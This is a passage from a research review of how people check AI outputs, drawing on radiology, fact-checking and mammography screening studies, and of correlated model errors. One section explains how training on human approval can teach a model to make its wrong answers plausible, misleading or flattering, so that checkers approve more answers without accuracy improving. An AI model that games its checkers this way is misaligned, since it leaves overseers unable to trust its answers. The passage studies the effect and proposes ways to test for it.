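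Other research also suggests that buying a model from a different company offers limited protection against shared mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measured error correlations separately for good and bad cases, so the shared outcome could not account for them. Repeated answers from one model were almost identical, and errors from different models were still clearly positively correlated. After adjusting for model capability, the paper found no clear difference in correlation on bad cases between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

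*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models again resembled those of similar ability more than those from the same company. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the questions right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right.

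The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, as well as their average of 75%, even though it included some weak models. Someone who didn't know which model was best would therefore have done better to use the vote than to pick a model at random, although the researchers conclude that voting doesn't help. Correlated errors did make the vote less accurate. If 15 models with this average accuracy had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

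Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and say that the models collectively know the answer. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation (φ) of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula of Clemen and Winkler, nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so much of the problem was a single bias that a person could learn to look for.

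### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key can make two judges' mistakes look more correlated than they are, because when the key is wrong and both judges are right, both are marked wrong. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the measured correlation between their errors is 0.45, and in 95% of the cases where both are marked wrong, both are right. If each judge is right only 80% of the time, the measured correlation with the same key is 0.10.

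Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They probably don't explain much of the 0.41 correlation found by Shi and colleagues, who required their answer keys to be at least 90% accurate. If judges are right about 65% of the time, a key that is wrong 10% of the time would produce a correlation of only about 0.03.

Some questions are also unfair to both people and AI. All 15 models failed five of the questions about Colombian law. One of these asked about an official resolution that the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. A sixth question, which only one model got right, offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an option. A second AI can't correct such errors, and neither could a person with the same information, though a lawyer who could look up the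 resolution might get that question right.

Shared errors are even harder to interpret when the answer treated as correct is itself a human rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI system that grade work against a rubric, using human ratings as the standard. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised grading model's confident errors, and the errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each company's more advanced model. The AI judges may have learned the same habits in training, or all applied the rubric too literally. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. The data can't separate these explanations. A simple test of whether unwritten conventions caused the errors would be to add them to the rubric, which should then bring all the AI judges closer to the human ratings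 at once.

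## Experiments in which people check AI answers

A checker usually sees the AI's answer before she decides, so her verdict depends on both what she knows and how she weighs that answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how 227 professional radiologists weighed AI answers. The figures below come from the version released in August 2026.

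### Radiologists and an AI reading the same X-ray

The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had certain chest abnormalities, and recommended whether to follow up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. One group of 33 judged every patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would be unlikely to remember their earlier answers. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

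The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%. The AI's average effect was near zero because its predictions improved radiologists' estimates when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them worse when it was uncertain.

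Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, at least on average, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes. To find out which, the researchers fitted this formula:

log odds of her final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of her estimate without the AI

The AI's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, and someone who weighed everything correctly would have b = d = 1. The best fit was b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. The formula fitted much better when the researchers calculated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of what the radiologist had already seen in the X-ray.

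Treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has seen could explain the harm, because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain it, because an estimate that moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. On its own, that prediction multiplies the odds by 3.9. But the radiologist has noticed a suspicious patch and thinks the chance is 50%. If the AI usually gives patients with patches like this a 60% chance, then 30% is reassuring and she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the prediction as independent and gives it the weight of 0.26, she will raise her estimate to 59%.

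The radiologists showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model, while doing something close to their normal work. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their probability estimates on average, although using both sources correctly would have lowered them. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients, so they probably took the task seriously.

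Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should assign most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI was a research system from 2019 that read only the image, so the exact division of cases is out of date. The experiment also can't reveal mistakes that the five experts shared, because their opinion was the standard.

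### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A drop of 0.23 standard deviations is enough to move a typical result from the 50th percentile to the 41st.

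*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, reports that combining people with AI hurt performance in tasks where people made decisions and improved it in tasks where they created content. Checking an AI's answer is a decision task. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI alone was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI.

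Simple accounting explains why a good AI is hard to improve on. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the person's correction rate, and r the share of the AI's right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Then

accuracy with the person − accuracy of the AI alone = e × c − (1 − e) × r

Suppose a person checking an AI's answers corrects half of its errors. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, she improves on it as long as she changes fewer than 21% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it is wrong 5% of the time, that limit falls to 2.6%. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a more general theory on how often people and AI correct each other. From seven clinical case studies, they conclude that a large accuracy advantage for the AI can also make people correct a smaller share of its errors, in the same situations where they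 must spoil the fewest right answers to improve on it.

Most of the 106 experiments used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review of studies on generative AI, reports the same pattern. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The review shares almost no studies with the earlier one, and AI agents keep it up to date by finding and adding new studies. Its results suggest that the problem isn't fading, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone.

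The better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better. An average over experiments is also of little use for deciding how best to divide the work, since an organisation can let the AI decide some cases by itself.

### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several ways of dividing work between people and AI. (The figures here are from the August 2026 version.) Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a $20 prize for accurate probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so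 that, for instance, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People did much better than the AI where it was uncertain, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%. But they did worse than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. Among statements rated at about 24%, someone who always answered "false" would have been right 76% of the time, while the participants were right about 73% of the time.

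In the second stage, about 2,000 other people each worked under five policies, with eight statements per policy. The predictions in the table come from the first stage, and the time is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided by itself.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
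| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people its probabilities on every case, and more than halved the time people spent. Showing people the AI's probabilities on the remaining cases made no clear difference, because the AI was uncertain about those cases and its probabilities gave people little information.

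The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. At 20 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of human work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and who does the checking. The checkers here were amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement, and a professional with more time might improve accuracy more.

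### Why people gave the AI too little weight

The participants' main mistake was overrating their own evidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers fitted a formula like the one for radiologists and found that participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8, which is nearly right, and their own a weight of 1.6. The researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while weighting the AI's evidence correctly would add only 0.1.

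The radiologists had made the opposite mistake, giving the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess based on two experiments that also differed in many other ways. If it is right, amateurs would need feedback on their own accuracy, and professionals would need evidence of the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes another experiment in which people stuck to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. There the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability, so the tendency doesn't depend on having to interpret percentages.

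Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of this difference probably arose because statements that are easy for the AI are also quick for people to check. A fairer comparison is between people who saw the AI's probability and people who didn't, on the same kinds of statement. Seeing the probability saved 7 seconds on statements the AI rated above 75%, but only 1 second on uncertain statements.

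The lost effort lowered the accuracy of people's own judgement by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25%. However, organisations most need human checkers when the AI is confidently wrong, which is also when people were checking least.

### Predicting a policy from one curve

An organisation can't test every possible policy, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure one curve, V(x), the share of statements people judge correctly when shown an AI estimate that a statement has probability x of being true. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it is all they need to know about human behaviour to compare policies.

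If people see the AI's probability x for every statement, their accuracy is the average of V(x) over the statements. If they see no probabilities, they know only that about 65% of statements are true, so their accuracy should be V(65%), or 67.3%. If the AI decides a statement by itself, its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide every statement for which its accuracy exceeds V(x).

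How much to tell people about the remaining statements depends on the shape of the curve. People are right about 73% of the time when they see a rating of 24%, and about 79% of the time when they see a rating of 81%. If half the statements have each rating, people who see the ratings will be right about 76% of the time. People who learn only that the average is about 52% will be right about 63% of the time. Showing each rating is better here because the curve bends upwards. If people stopped making an effort as soon as the AI seemed confident, the curve could bend the other way, and it would be better to hide some of the AI's confidence from them.

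The main objection is that this method largely assumes that human and AI judgements are independent. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI. She will be right half the time on statements that the AI rates at 50%. On an equal mix of statements that it correctly rates at 0% and 100%, she will always be right, even without seeing the ratings. The average rating is 50% in both cases, so the method predicts the same accuracy for both.

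In this experiment, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. These correlations were large enough to cause a visible error in the predictions. People without AI were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for them. The benefit of showing people the AI's probabilities was 3.5 points instead of the predicted 6.2, partly because of this higher baseline and partly because assisted participants did slightly worse in the second stage.

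With more overlap between human and AI judgements, the method could be badly wrong. If they were perfectly correlated, people in this calculation would be right 73.5% of the time with or without the AI, but the method would still predict that the AI improved their accuracy by 6.2 points. Radiologists and an AI reading the same X-ray are much closer to this case than people with a search engine and GPT-4o are. An organisation can avoid this error by measuring how some people perform without the AI, as these researchers did, instead of predicting it.

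The researchers also used the same curve to predict results with a better AI. They replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web search. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, they would be right a predicted 83.0% of the time. The best division of work would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

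No one has tested these predictions on new participants. A model that searches the web will find many of the sources that people find, so its errors may overlap more with theirs, leaving people even less to contribute. Flaws in the answer key also matter at this level of accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share holds generally, Sol was actually wrong on only about 5% of statements, and a person who "corrected" it would often have introduced a mistake.

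### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In the fact-checking experiment, people saw only a number. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked whether people would make better use of other kinds of help. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker, built on an older Gemini model, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and rated it. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the majority rating. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it.

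Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Using the human answer for these sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then ran ten experiments at the same time, each with a separate group of about 72 paid online raters. One group had no help, one saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate, and the other eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups. The last group's accuracy where the AI was wrong is calculated from its other two figures.

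| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Reasoning and ratings helped raters most when the AI was right, but they lowered the correction rate (the middle column of figures) from 61.5% to about 45%. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI had often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion, and people who saw only the sources could reach their own conclusions.

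Raters who saw the AI's rating and confidence score, without any evidence or reasoning, also corrected fewer errors than raters with no help. The scores were fairly well calibrated, but they were all low on these sentences, so raters couldn't use them to decide which of the AI's ratings to reject. Raters who saw the debate didn't over-rely on the AI, but the debate didn't help them even when the AI was right. It had twice as much text as any other format, and raters may have ignored it.

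By the earlier accounting, if the rates in the table applied at other AI error rates, the AI alone would be best when it was wrong less than about 24% of the time. Giving people search results and quotations would be best above about 26%, and adding the AI's reasoning and ratings would be best only between those two rates. People improve on the AI's answers by disagreeing with them, so reasoning that persuades people to agree removes most of their contribution.

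The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from ratings. The experiment compared nine kinds of help, and even if none of them worked, at least one result as strong as the one for evidence would occur by chance up to about one time in five. In a repeat with a bonus for accuracy, evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which could also have been due to chance. The drop in the correction rate among raters who saw reasoning and ratings is much too large to be explained by chance, and it appeared again in the repeat. Shi and colleagues also found that correction rates fell when AI assisted their raters.

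Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, train a language model to pick out facts that are relevant to a decision but that an existing recommendation doesn't already reflect. For a doctor with an AI's reading of an X-ray, these might be findings in the patient's written records. *COMPLLLM* reports that showing people such facts improved their decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. The tool could reduce double-counting because it leaves out what the recommendation already covers.

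### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues got their best result by showing raters evidence and using their answers only where the AI was uncertain. In a further experiment, 264 raters saw search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining those answers with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

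Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had invited everyone from the earlier experiments back. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the uncertain sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer helped these raters significantly, and the AI's full output with ratings and confidence made them less accurate. An experiment lasting an hour or two may therefore show how AI help affects beginners, but an organisation needs to know how it affects people who have done the job for months.

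The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

However, wrong advice can still mislead experienced people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

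Deliberately giving people wrong AI suggestions helps researchers separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians' accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but according to the paper, the AI may have been wrong mainly on cases that were difficult for everyone.

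People can give an AI too little weight and also follow its mistakes. Radiologists did the first in one experiment and the second in another. Jain's raters did both, rejecting 14% of the AI's right ratings and accepting about 55% of its wrong ones. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so they needed a better way to tell its right ratings from its wrong ones.

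### When errors are rare

All these experiments gave people many errors to find. GPT-4o was wrong about 27% of the time, the AI fact-checker was wrong on 40% of the uncertain sentences, and 30% of the mammograms had a wrong suggestion. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also learned the correct answer after each statement. People who check a good AI at work may see one error in a hundred answers and rarely hear about the errors they miss.

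People can miss more errors simply because errors are rare. In the visual-search experiments described earlier, this happened mainly because people became less willing to say that they saw something. According to signal detection theory, this may be a sensible response to rarity rather than laziness. To make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, a checker should raise her threshold for reporting an error by ln(99)/d' standard deviations when the share of items with errors falls from 50% to 1%. For a checker with a d' of 2.3, that is 2.0 standard deviations, close to the average shift of 1.8 in those experiments.

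Suppose this checker examines 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. If she keeps the threshold that was best when half were wrong, she misses about 13 errors and rejects about 1,240 correct outputs. If she moves it to minimise her total mistakes, she rejects only 8 correct outputs but misses 80 of the 100 errors, which makes her check almost useless for catching them. Keeping the old threshold makes sense if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. An organisation that wants her to keep it has to accept the false alarms and give her time to deal with them. Praising her for agreeing with the AI 99% of the time would work against this.

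Sending people only the outputs the AI is uncertain about makes errors more common in what they see, which should keep them more willing to reject outputs. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 12% of all sentences but 40% of those it sent to people. However, nobody checks the confident outputs, which contained more than half of the AI's errors in that study (about 125 of 236). Checking a random sample of the confident outputs would show how common such errors are, but checkers would find few of them and might become less willing to reject outputs. Planted errors could counteract this.

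### Training that favours unnoticed errors

Experiments usually treat the AI's mistakes as fixed, but AI companies also use human judgements to train their models. Training a model to produce answers that people approve discourages the errors they notice but not those they miss. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable human feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading or flattering answers.

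Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of its 20 wrong answers, 10 are obviously wrong and 10 are plausible. A checker approves every right answer, one in ten of the obvious errors and nine in ten of the plausible ones, so she approves 90 answers. The AI then trains on her verdicts. It can learn to make all its wrong answers plausible this way, but it can't learn the right answers to the 20 hard questions.

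| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Answers the checker approves | 90 | 98 |
| Her miss rate | 50% | 90% |
| Odds that an approved answer is right | 8 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |

Her approval rate has risen by eight points although the AI is no more accurate, so her approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is right. This can happen without the AI or the checker intending to deceive anyone. In practice, training also teaches models to give more right answers, so the overall error rate may well fall. But the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people like her miss, so a miss rate measured before training will be too low.

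The assistant that Jain and colleagues built may have had a mild form of this problem. They trained a scoring model on people's preferences between pairs of the AI's outputs. For each sentence, they then showed raters the highest-scoring output among those that agreed with the AI's majority rating. When that rating was wrong, raters saw the argument for it that the scoring model predicted people would like best. This may partly explain why raters corrected so few errors once they saw the reasoning. Showing some raters a randomly chosen output instead would test this explanation.

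A company can test its own models for the same effect by having experts recheck a random sample of approved answers from before and after training. The experts need more time and better sources than the people whose verdicts the model trained on. If approval rises much faster than accuracy in the sample, the model is learning to satisfy its checkers. The experts' verdicts need to stay out of the training data, or the model will also start learning which errors the experts miss.

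## Checking in hospitals, software and mathematics

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Some programmes have now given part of that work to an AI.

### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022 to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of scans needed only one reader, which cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

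The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

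| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the results as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, since the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

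The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit.

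The trial used a second radiologist only for high-scoring scans, where cancer was most likely, and gave every reader the AI's marks. It therefore doesn't show that a second radiologist adds nothing. In a retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had the top score from the older version of the software. If a tenth of scans get that score, such cancers are about 60 times as common among them as among the rest. But only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, had the top score, so a MASAI-style rule would give most of those scans to one reader.

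*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different design, used in ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If neither flagged a scan, a high AI score could still send it to their joint discussion. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings, but both radiologists still have to read every scan.

MASAI is one trial, in one country, with one AI system. Non-randomised studies elsewhere have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after it introduced AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

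### When people overrule a correct AI

An AI could also replace the second reader on every scan. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They combined the first radiologist's original decision with the output of a Google AI system. Where a centre's rules called for arbitration, usually because the two disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in about the next three years.

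| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

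The AI flagged many cancers that the original readers had missed, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The pairs of arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. One likely reason is that they tended to miss the same kinds of cancer as the original readers.

But the arbitrators had some reason to overrule the AI. In the AI arm, they spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and missed about 117 cancers, or one cancer for every 33 unnecessary recalls avoided. The AI was also sometimes right by luck. Experts had marked the position of 84 of the overruled cancers, and in 36 of these the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there would have found nothing.

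Overall, the AI arm did about as well as two people, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%. Both figures are low because they count cancers found up to three years later. At screening, the AI arm detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two people, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the same replacement and predicted 17.7% more detections. Arbitration may explain part of the gap, since a simulation can easily miss how often people will reject the AI's correct findings, but the companion study also used more screening services. When the researchers ran the system on current patients at 12 sites, its scores had shifted and its threshold needed resetting.

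### What a reading costs

Replacing the second reader halved the number of readings in London but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%.

Even a large cut in reading may save radiologists little of their working time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that Norwegian radiologists took a median of 25 seconds and an average of 41 seconds per reading. At 41 seconds per reading, MASAI's AI group saved roughly ten hours per 1,000 women. Hovda and colleagues assumed a full minute per reading, to be safe, and calculated that using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in Norway would save 4.5% of radiologists' total work at the breast centres.

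A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so saving one minute per woman saves no time overall if the AI leads to one more recall for every 60 women. That would raise Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 4.9%. The work of checking includes the follow-up after a checker says "fail", and in screening the follow-up is most of the work.

### Does checking with AI wear away skill?

These comparisons assume that radiologists will stay as good as they are now, which a study of colonoscopy gives some reason to doubt. Gan and Gan cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied several centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After AI was introduced, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

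The study was observational, and the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If 40% of patients had an adenoma throughout, doctors went from detecting adenomas in 71% of those patients to 56%, which would be a serious loss of skill or attention. But if doctors used the AI mainly for patients at higher risk, and only 32% of patients examined without it had an adenoma, their success rate did not change. *Augmentation or erosion* counts randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy among the strongest evidence that AI helps while it is running, but those trials don't establish what happens to doctors when it is off.

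Evidence from aviation makes a loss of skill more plausible. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

Gan and Gan propose a model of how an organisation could lose skill without anyone being careless. In the model, staff forget part of what they know in each period. The organisation can pay for training or for practice in doing the work by hand, and it tries to minimise the sum of these costs and the harm from missed errors. An automated checker adds its evidence to the staff's own, but it sometimes stops working and leaves them with much less help.

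| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All these figures come from a simulation with invented costs, so they only illustrate the argument. The organisation with the strong checker stops practising because skill adds little while the checker works. If its staff had the skill of those with the weak checker, they would catch 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3%. When the checker is down, which is a fifth of the time in the simulation, the same skill would raise the share of errors they catch from 21.5% to 75.0%.

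The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes the failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weak checker. Whether that is good enough depends on whether errors during a failure would be catastrophic or merely expensive. In the simulation, keeping staff skilled enough to catch at least half of errors during any failure adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker. That organisation could also tell staff to be stricter while the checker is down. If they rejected 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure.

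Promising to retrain people when the checker fails doesn't help much, because training takes time. If staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training first helps after four periods, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times the skill that the job requires. American nuclear regulators instead require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

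The colonoscopy result is consistent with the model's prediction that people lose skill, but it doesn't test the model's explanation, which is that their employer cuts their practice. The doctors were still performing colonoscopies, so if they did get worse, it was probably because working with AI changed how they examined the colon. A hospital could find out by regularly testing the same doctors without AI on cases with known answers, and recording how much unaided work each had done between tests.

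### Reviewing AI-written code

A screening centre would notice if its second radiologist didn't turn up, but a software team can lose a check without noticing. Gan and Gan point out that code may compile even when an automated scanner has failed to analyse it, so the team goes on releasing changes.

To judge how useful human review of AI-written code is, a team needs to know both how long reviewers spend on each change and how many defects they miss. The records of 10,000 developers described earlier cover only review time.

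Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are not a good substitute for measurement. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is only of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys about time saved. The trial measured time spent on whole tasks, not on review alone.

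Software teams have an advantage over hospitals because automated tests can reveal many errors within minutes. That advantage shrinks if an AI writes the tests as well as the code. Suppose it makes a slip in 8% of changes and misunderstands the request in another 2%. Its tests catch 90% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, because they are based on the same misreading of the request. That leaves slips in 0.8% of changes and misunderstandings in 2%, so 71% of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. A reviewer would then do better to compare what the code does with what the customer asked for than to reread the code for slips.

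She also needs to have learned enough to do this. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned to use a programming library. The effect depended on how they worked with the AI.

### Proofs that software can check

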